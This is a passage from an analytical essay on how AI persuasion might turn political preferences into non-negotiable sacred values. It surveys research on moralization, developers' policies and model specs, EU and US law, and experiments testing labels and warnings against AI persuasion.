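A wage campaigner could come to like an employer after a pleasant conversation and still regard $17 an hour as an assault on workers' dignity. Disliking the other side doesn't rule out a deal either, since companies that detest each other sign contracts every day. Ginges and colleagues offered specific trades to people who had first said that no benefit would be enough, but none of the AI experiments did this.

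Lower hostility might still help indirectly. If a sense of threat helps make positions sacred, a chatbot that corrected exaggerated beliefs about opponents could keep some preferences negotiable. In the study by Lira Luttges and colleagues, the effect faded over a week, which suggests that one conversation wouldn't be enough.

### Practical arguments and symbolic concessions

In the experiments by Kodapanakkal and colleagues, nonmoral arguments lowered people's moral conviction. An LLM can easily write such arguments, but nobody appears to have tested whether AI-written ones have the same effect.

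Two findings suggest that any benefit would be modest. The human-written arguments didn't make people more willing to compromise, and the chatbot that Lyu and colleagues built to argue from outcomes didn't detectably weaken people's attachment to moral rules.

Symbolic concessions are more promising for an established sacred value, but they are harder for AI to supply because the other side has to make the sacrifice itself. When a chatbot poses as an opponent and agrees with the user, neither the chatbot nor the party it claims to represent gives anything up. Employers who consider the freedom to set wages sacred, for example, would have to publicly acknowledge a right to a living wage themselves and lose some standing with other employers.

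An LLM could help them prepare by searching thousands of statements for the acknowledgment campaigners care about most, suggesting wording that employers could honestly sign, and checking how the text would sound in another language. But if campaigners learned that a machine had written the apology, they might doubt that anyone meant it. No published experiment appears to have tested whether AI help makes such a concession more likely, or whether people with sacred values would accept one that AI had drafted.

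## Is it always bad for people to treat a political position as non-negotiable?

Anyone who tries to soften absolute refusals assumes that people would be better off without them. That is plausible when someone refuses to accept any minimum wage other than $20 an hour, but most of us would think less of a politician who named the sum for which she would bring back slavery. If some sacred values are worth having, whether an AI does harm by creating one depends on what the value is, and perhaps on how the AI created it.

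### Why absolute values can damage politics

Sloman thinks sacred values get much of their power from saving people effort. A homebuyer has to decide how many minutes of commuting an extra room is worth, with no formula to help her, while someone who never drinks doesn't have to decide whether he has had enough. In politics, an absolute rule is also flattering, because a person who ignores a policy's costs can tell himself that he is just doing the right thing.

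Sloman's main example is the American argument over guns. Supporters of gun rights can appeal to a fundamental freedom in one sentence, while their opponents have to explain data on more than 45,000 gun deaths in 2023, from causes as different as suicide, homicide and accidents. The simpler case has an advantage whether or not it leads to the better policy.

Groups also use sacred values to decide who belongs. Republicans shun colleagues they consider Republicans in name only, and progressives ostracize people who aren't progressive enough. Members with doubts may learn to keep quiet, so the group no longer hears objections from the people it is most likely to listen to. Sloman admits to holding a sacred value himself. He believes that manufacturers should soon make only electric cars and that voters should not interfere.

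Sloman's remedy is to argue about consequences. People on both sides of the gun debate want fewer murders and suicides, so they can at least discuss how to achieve that. This works less well when the two sides want different things, as slaveholders and the people they enslaved did.

The worst cases combine certainty with violence. Paul Hill, who murdered an abortion doctor and the doctor's bodyguard, used his last words before execution to urge people who shared his view to "do what you have to do to stop it". *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* examines the same combination in states and mass movements. It defines fanaticism as absolute certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means. Using a classification it calls uncertain, it estimates that fanatics were responsible for 69% of deaths from mass violence since 1800,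 or about 174 million people.

These figures come from examining the motives behind known atrocities, so they don't show how often people with absolute beliefs turn violent. The essay also distinguishes fanaticism from strong moral conviction, citing Martin Luther King Jr., who held radical views for his time but sought allies, stayed open to evidence and opposed violence. The fanatics were also willing to trade millions of lives for a promised utopia, which an absolute rule against killing would have forbidden. The essay's list of the ten worst atrocities leaves out the Atlantic slave trade, whose organizers did their harm by putting a price on human beings. It killed more than 15 million people, mostly before 1800.

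### What a refusal to trade can protect

Immanuel Kant wrote in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) that everything has either a price or a dignity. We can replace a thing with a price with something of equal value, but a person has dignity and therefore no equivalent. On this view, someone who would permit slavery for a large enough benefit has misunderstood what a human being is, even if nobody ever offers the benefit.

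The British abolitionists who accepted compensation for slave owners compromised on how slavery would end, but not on whether it should. In 1833, Parliament voted to end slavery in most of the empire by paying slave owners £20 million, and it made many of the freed people go on working for their former owners as "apprentices". Some abolitionists objected that compensation treated human beings as property. If all of them had refused the deal on principle, emancipation might have come later. But without a movement that considered ending slavery non-negotiable, Parliament would have had much less reason to pay.

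The ban on torture is stricter. Under the 1984 UN Convention against Torture, "no exceptional circumstances whatsoever" can justify torture, not even war. Critics usually reply with the case of a captured terrorist who knows where a bomb is. Defenders can concede that torture might do more good than harm in that case and still want an absolute rule, because an interrogator who is allowed to torture whenever the stakes seem high enough will often decide that they are.

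*What Deontological Bars?*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, makes a similar argument about assassinating elected leaders. Some gun owner will always believe a leader's policies are bad enough to justify assassination. If people acted on such beliefs, every leader would face constant attempts, and the country would collapse or become a security state. A rule of this kind would have stopped Hill too.

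Someone who prefers to weigh consequences can accept this argument, because it is itself based on consequences. It supports an absolute rule only where people's judgment is likely to do worse than the rule, and most political positions would fail that test. For example, a rule against ever accepting $19 an hour doesn't seem to prevent any abuse.

Refusing to sell can also protect people from deals that benefit each of them individually but hurt them as a group. Suppose a landlord offers 1,000 tenants $20 each for their votes, and his candidate's victory would cost every tenant $500. If one vote has a 1 in 1,000 chance of deciding the election, selling it costs the seller an expected 50 cents. Each tenant gains by selling, but if they all sell, each ends up $480 worse off. Tenants who won't sell their votes at any price avoid this loss. A law against buying votes would also protect them, but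 it works better if people are ashamed to break it.

Treating a position as non-negotiable can also help weak parties in negotiations. Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) how a bargainer can benefit from being unable to back down. An employer can make a low offer if it knows workers will accept anything, but has to offer more if it knows they would rather strike. However, strong parties can use the same tactic.

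Moral argument also brings people into politics. Sloman quotes Marietta's conclusion that sacred rhetoric produces "greater citizen participation but lesser prospects for meaningful deliberation". Whether the gain is worth the loss depends on what people would otherwise settle for. In 1955, King and the other leaders of the Montgomery bus boycott first asked only for a fairer form of segregated seating. After the city refused, lawyers working with the movement sued to end bus segregation altogether, and won. The leaders' moral conviction hadn't stopped them from proposing a compromise, but that compromise would have kept the buses segregated.

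### Is absolute opposition to AI reasonable?

Some people now refuse to compromise on AI itself. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper by Oldemburgo de Mello, Côté and colleagues (2026), reports the views of representative samples of Americans on several uses of AI. Depending on the use, between 6% and 44% opposed it outright. Most opponents said their view applied universally and didn't depend on the consequences or on how much AI people used. These are typical signs of a protected value.

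If just over half of the opponents of each use answered this way, about 3% of Americans would be absolutists about the use with the fewest opponents, and 22% about the use with the most. The actual share of opponents who answered this way may vary more between uses. In an earlier version of the paper, most opponents disregarded risks and benefits for AI art, AI companionship and legal AI, but not for the fourth use.

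Opposition also seemed to be general, because a single underlying attitude best accounted for people's answers. But someone who is more opposed than most people to every use of AI can still find some uses much more acceptable than others. *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025) notes that people may welcome AI that assists radiologists and strongly oppose AI that decides on treatment by itself.

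The attitude also predicted behavior. The researchers invited participants back 75 or 573 days later for a task in which AI could help them. People who had scored one standard deviation higher on moralization used it 42% less. This is stronger evidence than a survey answer because they gave up an advantage. But it doesn't show that they would have refused however much AI would have helped, and some may have used it less because they found it unreliable or unpleasant.

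People who moralized AI usually defended their opposition in practical terms. They may have been rationalizing a gut reaction, or choosing reasons they expected others to accept. *why smart people make weak arguments* argues that incentives mislead intellectuals and artists whose livelihoods AI threatens. It raises the same suspicion about people who profit from AI hype.

In 2026, several writers disagreed about whether such opposition is reasonable. Oldemburgo de Mello's *AI's Fiercest Critics Are Opting Out of the Conversations That Matters Most* appeared in June with an introduction by the psychologist Michael Inzlicht, a co-author of the working paper. Inzlicht called AI a "normal technology" and complained of strong opinions that people sometimes refuse to examine. In August, Oldemburgo de Mello published *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* According to Inzlicht's introduction,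 Oldemburgo de Mello grants in this essay that absolute opposition could be reasonable, then asks whether it is, given what we know about AI and moralization.

Harper (2026), in *There Is Already a Word for the Deep Moral Failures of AI*, offers a reason to think that treating a political position as non-negotiable is not always bad. Harper's word for these failures is "sin", and one example is companies that market digital girlfriends to heartsick people. Harper argues that we have to start from the idea that humans have a nature or essence which technology must not invade. If that is right, listing the benefits of AI misses the point, much like telling an abolitionist that plantations were productive.

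But people have been confident about human nature before and badly wrong, as when opponents of interracial marriage argued that it was unnatural. People who won't let any evidence change their minds will hold on to a principle whether it is sound or mistaken.

Others moralize AI deliberately. The online comment *A plea for having the courage to morally stigmatize the people working in the AGI industry* is about companies trying to build artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at most intellectual work. It argues that critics who accuse these companies of risking everyone's children will seem insincere if they won't condemn the people involved. This is partly right, because people do judge how serious a warning is by how the speaker behaves. But the comment also calls AI developers "evil" and expresses a wish to see them punished, which is closer to dividing people into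 "us" and "them" than to King's search for allies.

### When would AI's influence be wrong?

Suppose a man who supports a $20 minimum wage talks to a chatbot every evening for a month, and by the end he won't consider anything less. A union organizer could have had the same effect on him, and few people would object. Anyone who thinks only the chatbot's influence was wrong needs to explain how the two cases differ.

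The chatbot may have deceived him. It might have invented its evidence, or its developer might have told it to promote the $20 wage without informing users, as Velez and colleagues did with arguments about UBI. In *Sophistry on Steroids?*, McKenna considers the subtler complaint that LLMs resemble the popular image of the ancient Greek sophists, who would argue for any conclusion whether or not they believed it. A chatbot that expresses outrage at low pay would defend low pay if instructed to.

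McKenna doubts that this lack of commitment is a fault in itself, since people often lie because they have a stake in the outcome. Honesty also wouldn't stop a preference from becoming sacred. If a union clearly labeled its chatbot as a campaigner and checked every fact, the man might still refuse $19.

Perhaps the chatbot bypassed his reasoning. McKenna starts from Mitchell and Douglas's definition of rational persuasion as intentionally changing someone's attitude only by giving reasons that the person recognizes as reasons. An argument about workers' dignity can meet this standard, and finding it convincing isn't irrational just because a machine supplied it. Flattery would not meet it, and neither would making the man feel that decent people will reject him if he settles for less.

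Strong emotion is harder to classify. British campaigners against the slave trade circulated a diagram of the slave ship *Brookes* showing hundreds of people packed below deck. The diagram horrified readers by giving them accurate information, and a reader who felt nothing had arguably understood it less well than one who was horrified.

Even a fair argument might leave the man less able to reason later if its conclusion is that he should never weigh the alternatives again. McKenna quotes John Stuart Mill's warning that "He who knows only his own side of the case, knows little of that", and describes a future in which people repeat opinions that nobody can explain anymore. McKenna is unsure how AI would bring this about. But it can be sensible to stop reconsidering. An alcoholic who has decided never to drink again has good reason not to reconsider that decision at every party.

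McKenna worries most about reach. People depend on one another for arguments on each side of an issue, a system McKenna calls the "marketplace of arguments". AI can produce huge numbers of arguments, but only a few companies have the resources to build leading models. Suppose 100 writers publish articles about a $20 minimum wage, 50 for and 50 against, and a company adds 900 equally good articles in favor. Someone who picks an article at random will now get one in favor 95% of the time, even if every article is honest. No union organizer could shift the balance that much, and McKenna argues that it would be a problem even if the company meant well.

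However, producing many arguments doesn't guarantee much influence. McKenna expects persuasion to remain difficult because people look for signs that a source is untrustworthy. Newspaper owners have long reached millions of readers, rival companies may promote opposing views, and a campaign can adapt an existing model without building its own. The objection also applies to any large-scale influence, even when it makes people's positions less absolute. It would apply, for example, to a company that talked millions of users out of their unconditional opposition to torture.

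Rules about acceptable uses won't necessarily end the argument. McKenna imagines health officials using AI to promote a new vaccine. People who trust the vaccine would see a public service, while skeptics would see propaganda and might turn against AI too.

We could instead judge the chatbot by what the man now thinks he is justified in doing. Voting against every politician who would accept $19 is an ordinary democratic right, but if he thinks he is justified in attacking them, the chatbot has contributed to something far worse, even if it was honest. This is a serious concern because AI-written arguments in experiments by Hendricks and colleagues made people more willing to justify violence.

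But an argument can encourage violence without mentioning it. Many people share Hill's belief that abortion is murder but would never hurt anyone, so a developer can't easily tell which listener will conclude, as Hill did, that violence is justified. Some arguments for force also have respectable defenders. The abolitionist William Lloyd Garrison was a pacifist for decades, yet he supported the Union in the American Civil War.

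Influence can be objectionable even when it doesn't make people more violent. Suppose a company instructed its chatbot to strengthen users' belief that torture is always wrong. Many people would welcome the result, but the company would still have influenced the moral views of millions of people without telling anyone.

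## What do developers' rules and the law say about political persuasion by AI?

Developers and lawmakers have mostly written rules against lies, hidden identities, personal targeting and incitement to violence. None of the main rules on AI and politics appears to mention moral conviction, sacred values or people's willingness to compromise. They would therefore usually allow an honest message from an openly identified source, even if it turned a preference into a sacred value.

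Three requests to a chatbot help show where the limits are. Suppose a US state is about to vote on a ballot measure to raise its minimum wage to $20 an hour.

- A student asks for a neutral explanation of the dispute.
- A volunteer for the campaign supporting the measure asks for a newspaper op-ed arguing that lower pay is an insult to workers' dignity.
- A consultant asks for 5,000 social media posts, each tailored to a different voter, saying that anyone who would settle for $19 is betraying the workers.

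The op-ed resembles the messages that raised moral conviction in the hiring experiments, while the posts attack compromise directly.

### What OpenAI lets campaigns do

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in the version that took effect on November 20, ban political campaigning, lobbying, election interference, and manipulating people or exploiting their vulnerabilities. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines campaigning as creating or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. This is narrower than a literal ban on campaigning, which would rule out the op-ed. Campaigns can still get help with a speech or talking points that a person will deliver.

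OpenAI's examples don't include op-eds, but it probably allows a single article under the volunteer's own name, which is much like a speech. OpenAI tells campaigns to ask whether they are setting up a workflow that produces or adapts messages at scale, or that automates sending them. Writing one article involves no such workflow, even if a newspaper delivers it to 200,000 people.

The consultant's posts break OpenAI's rules. OpenAI bans individualized campaign messages, even if a human reviews each one before it goes out, and bans using its tools to decide which voter should receive which message. It also bans fake comments and testimonials. These rules apply to every user, including people with no connection to an official campaign.

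OpenAI would ban 5,000 tailored posts even if they praised compromise, and the op-ed could call compromise a betrayal without breaking the campaigning rule. The company says its limits are meant to give the public and governments more time to adapt to AI, not to judge which arguments are bad for democracy.

The definition also leaves out issues, since it covers only candidates, parties and ballot measures. If the consultant ordered the same posts in a year with no wage measure on the ballot, the bans on lobbying, manipulation or fake comments might still apply, but the clearest rule against mass political messaging would not. That omission matters if positions become sacred through years of repetition rather than in the last weeks of a campaign.

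### What OpenAI tells its models

The usage policies are for customers, but OpenAI also has a formal framework for how its models behave, the Model Spec, which it describes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company reorganized the Spec around five values on October 29, 2026. The value most relevant to political persuasion is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

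*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage saying that the model should consider whether new facts, consequences the user has missed or more time to reflect might change what the user wants. OpenAI's example is someone who might later regret sending an angry email. A campaigner who asks for help drafting a vow never to accept $19 is in a similar position, and the model could point out that workers might get no raise at all if the talks collapse. But it shouldn't treat its guess about what he would eventually decide as his decision. If he still wants to make the vow, nothing in the passage stops the model from helping him.

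The Spec also ranks instructions, starting with root rules, which nobody can override in a conversation. OpenAI's own messages to the model rank next, followed by instructions from the business that built the product, the user's requests, and finally guidelines, which context can override. Political neutrality is a default rather than a root rule, so the student gets a balanced explanation without asking for one, and the volunteer can ask for a one-sided op-ed.

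In its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI sets red lines that rule out some political uses. It promises not to let anyone use its models for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation", for undermining human autonomy or for "eroding participation in civic processes". Mowshowitz found these principles unchanged in the 2026 version. An earlier Spec also prohibited helping to manipulate the political views of particular people or groups, but allowed persuasive writing for a general audience.

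The red line against eroding participation is poorly suited to sacred values, because sacred rhetoric can draw people into politics. If a chatbot led more people to vote but made them refuse every compromise, it would still increase participation.

Hidden instructions, like those in the field experiment by Velez and colleagues, are a harder case. A business that builds a chatbot on OpenAI's models can give it instructions that users can't see and that outrank users' requests. The red line against manipulation ought to block instructions like those in the experiment. When OpenAI introduced an earlier Spec, it also said that its models should avoid steering users in pursuit of an agenda.

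But OpenAI writes the root rules, so they can't protect users from OpenAI. It has publicly promised to be open about the important rules behind its models' behavior in its own products, including ChatGPT. A secret campaign there would break that promise, but outsiders would still have to discover it.

Models also don't always follow their makers' rules. *SpecEval* (2025), an audit of 16 older models, gave GPT-4.1 an average score of 79% for following OpenAI's rules, but a lower score for avoiding political manipulation. The chatbots that Chen and colleagues tested later rarely refused to persuade people, so developers can't rely on refusals alone and have to look for misuse across accounts.

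OpenAI does investigate misuse, but it mainly looks for deception. When it banned the accounts behind the Russian think tank, it described covert influence operations as deceptive attempts to shape public opinion or politics by actors who hide their identity or intentions. A group that openly signed its posts about betrayal would not fit that description.

### When persuasion counts as a severe risk

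Some developers also have frameworks for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release without extra protection. These concern what the model can do, regardless of who uses it. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, included persuasion. A model reached the highest threshold for persuasion if it could produce content persuasive enough to convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their natural interest. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* quotes part of this definition.

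Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped persuasion as a risk category and kept three others: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm, which requires thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It said it would handle persuasion through the Model Spec, its limits on campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse.

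Fortune (2025) reported that some critics highlighted the removal. Mowshowitz accepts that many persuasion problems need a society-wide response, but argues that this doesn't excuse OpenAI from dealing with them. The original threshold would have been a poor test for sacralization anyway, because a model could make 2% of voters absolutist without being able to convince nearly everyone, and a worker who holds out for $20 isn't obviously acting against his own interest.

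Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to the risks covered by its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. A model reaches the framework's threshold if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings over the course of their interactions with it, and if this could reasonably result in severe harm on a large scale.

An election could be such a setting, and honest arguments can change beliefs substantially, so this threshold might cover mass sacralization. But evaluators would have to measure willingness to compromise as well as agreement with a policy. The threshold triggers a review of the model's safeguards rather than a refusal, so it doesn't forbid any particular message, including the op-ed and the consultant's posts.

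xAI's August 2025 risk framework concentrates on dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. It has no comparable threshold for political persuasion.

### Anthropic, Google, xAI and downloadable models

Claude's constitution, which Anthropic published in January 2026, is the company's main document on how its models should behave. Under it, Claude should by default be even-handed on contested political questions, use neutral language and not share its opinions on divisive issues. It should also be able to make the best case for most positions when a user asks. The honesty rules apply only to what Claude sincerely asserts, so writing a persuasive op-ed at a user's request does not count as lying.

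The constitution is more demanding about Claude's own attempts to influence people. Claude may use evidence, sound arguments, and appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant, but not techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses. It should help people think independently, partly because it talks to so many people that nudging each of them a little could shift a whole society's views.

The constitution also says Claude should avoid damaging the structures that support good public discussion, collective decisions and self-government. This comes closer to covering sacralization than anything in OpenAI's rules, since a legislature that can't compromise is bad at making collective decisions. But the principle is broad, Claude has to weigh it against others, and it doesn't single out arguments against compromise, so Claude could reasonably help with an op-ed that calls $20 non-negotiable.

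Anthropic's usage policy broadly prohibited campaign content until 2025. The version that took effect that September allows ordinary political writing but still bans deceptive political activity and voter targeting. It therefore allows the op-ed but not the 5,000 tailored posts. Anthropic also tests whether its models comply, as in its April 2026 test of influence operations.

Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI, last revised in December 2024, bans spam, impersonation and misleading claims about democratic processes, but doesn't ban campaigning in general. The policy would probably apply if the consultant posted through fake accounts, but it might not if 5,000 real volunteers each posted one message under their own name.

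xAI's acceptable use policy of January 2025 is looser still. It tells users to obey the law, avoid harming people and respect the company's safeguards, and appears to have no specific rule on campaigning. After Grok began raising "white genocide" in unrelated conversations, xAI started publishing the standing instructions it gives the chatbot. This makes a crude change easier to spot, but a company can also give a model political leanings through training, which published instructions wouldn't reveal.

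All these rules depend on the company controlling access to its model. Developers of open-weight models publish the numbers that determine how the model behaves, so anyone with suitable computers can run a copy. The developer can't read conversations with that copy or close an abusive user's account. Users can replace the developer's instructions and retrain the model until it stops refusing requests.

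Some open-weight licenses include rules of conduct. Meta's policy for its Llama models bans disinformation and fake online engagement. DeepSeek released its R1 model under the MIT license, which has no such rules. OpenAI has also released open-weight models, gpt-oss, and its conduct rule for them essentially requires users only to follow the law. The consultant could use a gpt-oss model to write all 5,000 posts without breaking OpenAI's ban on campaigning, because that ban covers OpenAI's services. Only the law and the social network's rules would then restrict the posts.

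### Manipulation in European law

The EU's AI Act has banned certain kinds of manipulation since February 2025, whoever made the model. Under Article 5, the makers and users of an AI system break the law if four conditions hold:

1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. These techniques materially distort people's behavior, or aim to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
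3. People therefore make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. That decision causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

If the consultant published the posts in an EU country and pretended they came from readers' neighbors, that could count as a deceptive technique. But a regulator would also have to show that the posts impaired readers' ability to decide and were likely to cause significant harm. Voting against a politician who would accept a lower wage is a normal democratic choice, so the case would probably fail on the harm requirement. The case would be stronger if the posts encouraged readers to attack that politician.

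If the posts were openly labeled and accurate, they would probably not meet even the first condition. In guidelines published in February 2025, the European Commission distinguished manipulation from lawful persuasion, which can appeal to emotion as well as reason if it is transparent and respects people's autonomy. An honest appeal to workers' dignity fits that description of lawful persuasion, even if some readers then refuse every compromise.

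Article 5 also bans harmful systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. This may protect some users at risk of radicalization. But loneliness isn't on the list, so the ban would not necessarily cover a companion chatbot that fed an isolated man's grievances.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, helps developers show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories with the most capable models must assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. The code describes this as strategically distorting the beliefs or behavior of large populations or important decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalized targeting. The description includes persuasion as well as deception, so a developer couldn't dismiss the risk just because its model's arguments were true.

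OpenAI signed the code three months after it dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, so the company still has to assess manipulation for the European market. Anthropic and Google also signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains this requirement, and Meta refused to sign. Open-weight models aren't exempt if they are capable enough, but assessing a model before release doesn't limit what users can do with their copies.

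The code doesn't define "distortion", which makes it hard to apply to sacred values. A man who considers the moral case for $20 and decides never to settle for less may have changed his mind in a healthy way.

The AI Act separately classifies systems intended to influence elections or voting as high-risk, so their makers must manage risks, keep records and allow human oversight. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them to as late as December 2027. They would apply more clearly to a chatbot built to win votes than to a general assistant that a volunteer uses to write an op-ed.

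### Political advertising in the EU

A separate EU regulation on political advertising has applied in full since October 2025. It covers messages designed to influence a vote or a law, as well as most messages from political actors, when someone pays for them or produces them as part of a campaign. It therefore covers the kind of issue advertising that OpenAI's definition leaves out. Each advertisement must carry a label and name its sponsor. The regulation doesn't cover opinions people express in a personal capacity, so the volunteer's op-ed would normally be exempt unless the campaign paid the newspaper to print it.

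The limits on targeting are more relevant to the 5,000 posts. A campaign can use personal data to target online political advertising only if it collected the data directly from the person and the person explicitly consented to this use. It cannot profile people using sensitive data, including their political opinions, so the consultant could not scan voters' profiles for strong supporters of the wage and send them the harshest posts.

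The regulation's targeting rules don't apply when a party or union emails its members and subscribers, as long as it doesn't use personal data to choose who gets which message. A union could therefore tell its whole mailing list that compromise is betrayal. Existing supporters are probably the audience that matters most for sacralization, but removing the exemption would make it harder for organizations to talk to their own members.

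### What US law allows

American law largely protects all three requests. The First Amendment bars the government from punishing most political speech, and in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) the Supreme Court held that a statement does not lose protection just because it is false. A sincere claim that $20 is a matter of dignity is even harder to restrict. Courts are still working out how this applies to text written by AI, but a person who publishes such text as their own message has a strong claim to protection.

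Incitement is a narrow exception. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the government can punish advocacy of lawbreaking only if the speaker intends to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. "Anyone who settles for $19 is a traitor" falls far short of that standard, and it would remain protected even if it made thousands of people slightly more accepting of violence, as the AI-written arguments did in the experiments by Hendricks and colleagues.

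The rules on how people deliver political messages are stricter:

- Federal law requires many paid online political advertisements to name who paid for them, and bars foreign nationals from spending money on US elections.
- In 2024, the Federal Communications Commission confirmed that its limits on robocalls cover AI-generated voices.
- California has banned the use of bots that hide their artificial identity to influence a vote since 2019.
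- By the end of 2025, more than half of US states had laws on AI-generated fakes in elections, typically about fabricated images, audio or video of candidates.

The consultant's posts might violate California's law if automated accounts pretended to be human, but not because of anything they said about compromise.

The First Amendment limits the government, not private companies. OpenAI can therefore ban mass campaign messages that Congress could not, but it can also drop the ban at any time.

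### The three requests compared

The table assumes that the student, the volunteer and the consultant make the same requests under each set of rules.

| Rules | Neutral explanation | Moral op-ed | 5,000 tailored posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, usage policies (November 2026) | Allowed | Probably allowed, though not mentioned | Banned |
| Anthropic, usage policy (September 2025) | Allowed | Allowed | Banned |
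| Google, prohibited uses (December 2024) | Allowed | Allowed | Banned if deceptive or spam |
| xAI, acceptable use policy (January 2025) | Allowed | Allowed | No specific rule on campaigning |
| Open-weight model under the MIT license | No restriction | No restriction | No restriction |
| DeepMind's manipulation threshold and the EU code | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed individually |
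| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Allowed | Allowed | Banned only if manipulative or deceptive and likely to cause significant harm |
| EU political advertising rules | Not covered | Not covered unless it is an advertisement | Labels required and targeting restricted |
| US law | Protected | Protected | Mostly protected, with some disclosure rules |

The rules that restrict the consultant do so because of the number of posts, the tailoring or the deception. A single untailored post with the same words would be acceptable almost everywhere.

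### Could a rule protect willingness to compromise?

A rule against sacralization would be much harder to enforce than a rule against fake accounts. An investigator can check who runs an account and can often check whether a claim is true. But to show that a message made a position sacred, an investigator would have to find out what trade-offs readers would have accepted on that position before and after reading the message.

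A company could instead ban certain words or arguments, such as calling a demand non-negotiable. That would be easier to enforce, but it would stop a campaigner from saying that torture is wrong whatever the benefits. In the United States, a government ban of this kind would almost certainly be unconstitutional, because it would favor people who want to compromise over people who don't.

Setting a default for what chatbots say unprompted would be less intrusive. OpenAI and Anthropic already tell their models not to push political opinions on users. They could also tell them not to call compromise a betrayal unless the user asks for that argument, and to mention settlements each side might accept when explaining a dispute. The student would learn that some supporters of the $20 wage would take $17 with a tax credit, and the volunteer could still get the op-ed.

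## Which safeguards have been tested, and what should be measured next?

Researchers have tested several safeguards against AI persuasion, including labels, warnings and instructions to keep to the truth. Labels on AI-written text had no detectable effect, while some warnings reduced the change in people's opinions by a quarter to a half. None of these experiments measured willingness to compromise. Their results are relevant to sacred values only if whatever weakens persuasion also makes people less likely to start treating a preference as sacred.

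### Labels

In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o about one of four policies, such as paying salaries to college athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI model had generated the message, some that a human policy expert had written it, and the rest were told nothing about the author.

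The messages moved people's views by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. People who saw the AI label moved 0.11 points more than people who saw no label, with a margin of error from 1.73 points less to 1.96 points more. Even a 1.73-point reduction would be less than a fifth of the average effect. Almost 95% of those who saw the AI label believed it, so few had overlooked it.

A blunter label might work better, because calling the model an "expert" may have offset any distrust of AI. The researchers also chose issues that few people argue about and corrected the factual errors in the messages by hand.

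*Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments in which labels on AI-made pictures reduced belief in the pictures' implied claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. A photograph persuades people because it seems to record a real event, so it loses most of its value as evidence once they learn that a machine made it. But an argument that workers deserve a wage they can live on is equally good or bad whoever wrote it. Labels may therefore be least effective against moral arguments, the kind of message most likely to moralize an issue.

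### Warnings and lessons

A warning can give people a reason to doubt what an LLM tells them. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a four-sentence warning in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. It said that LLMs aren't always accurate or balanced, can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasize one side of an issue. Participants then discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1 or one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5.

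The warnings reduced attitude change by an average of 48%. In points, the average reduction was only 2.06, about a quarter of the 8.42 points people moved without a warning. The two figures probably differ because people moved much further on some topics than others, and each average weights the topics differently. Telling people which side the AI would take added no detectable protection. The warnings didn't significantly reduce trust in AI.

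The LLM argued against participants' initial views unless those views were near the middle of the scale. A campaigner whose chatbot agrees with him has less reason to look for bias, so the same warning might do less to stop his preference from becoming sacred.

Warnings about political bias have a clearer downside, because they can also weaken arguments that experts support. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested 2,144 Americans who held a belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT then argued for the economists' view. Telling people beforehand that ChatGPT's training data favored the opposing party reduced persuasion by 23%, or by 28% when the warning also linked OpenAI's chief executive to that party.

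In this experiment, the warnings made people less likely to accept a chatbot's correction of a mistaken belief. Those who got the stronger warning also trusted AI slightly less afterward and argued back more. Someone who already sees politics as a struggle against enemies might become more rigid if told that the chatbot is on the enemy's side, though the study didn't test this.

DiGiuseppe and Robison tested a milder notice that AI systems may be biased despite their designers' efforts, and it changed the result by only 0.017 SD. The warning Orchinik and Rand used may have worked better because it mentioned motives and manipulation.

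PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* reports that neither a warning beforehand nor an explanation afterward reduced the shift in attitudes among people who wrote with an AI assistant that suggested biased text. The assistant also influenced people more than similar suggestions they only read, according to the abstract in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*. Perhaps people who accept a suggestion come to see the argument as their own. If so, a volunteer who uses a chatbot to write an op-ed about workers' dignity may harden her own views more than her readers'.

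A longer lesson might give broader protection. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), Fan, Ge and colleagues had some of their 274 participants play an LLM going through training, while the others watched a video about the history of AI. The role-players had 42% lower odds of giving in when a chatbot later asked for a donation, asked for money without giving a cause or recommended a hotel. The result was barely statistically significant, and none of the tasks involved politics.

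### Instructions to tell the truth

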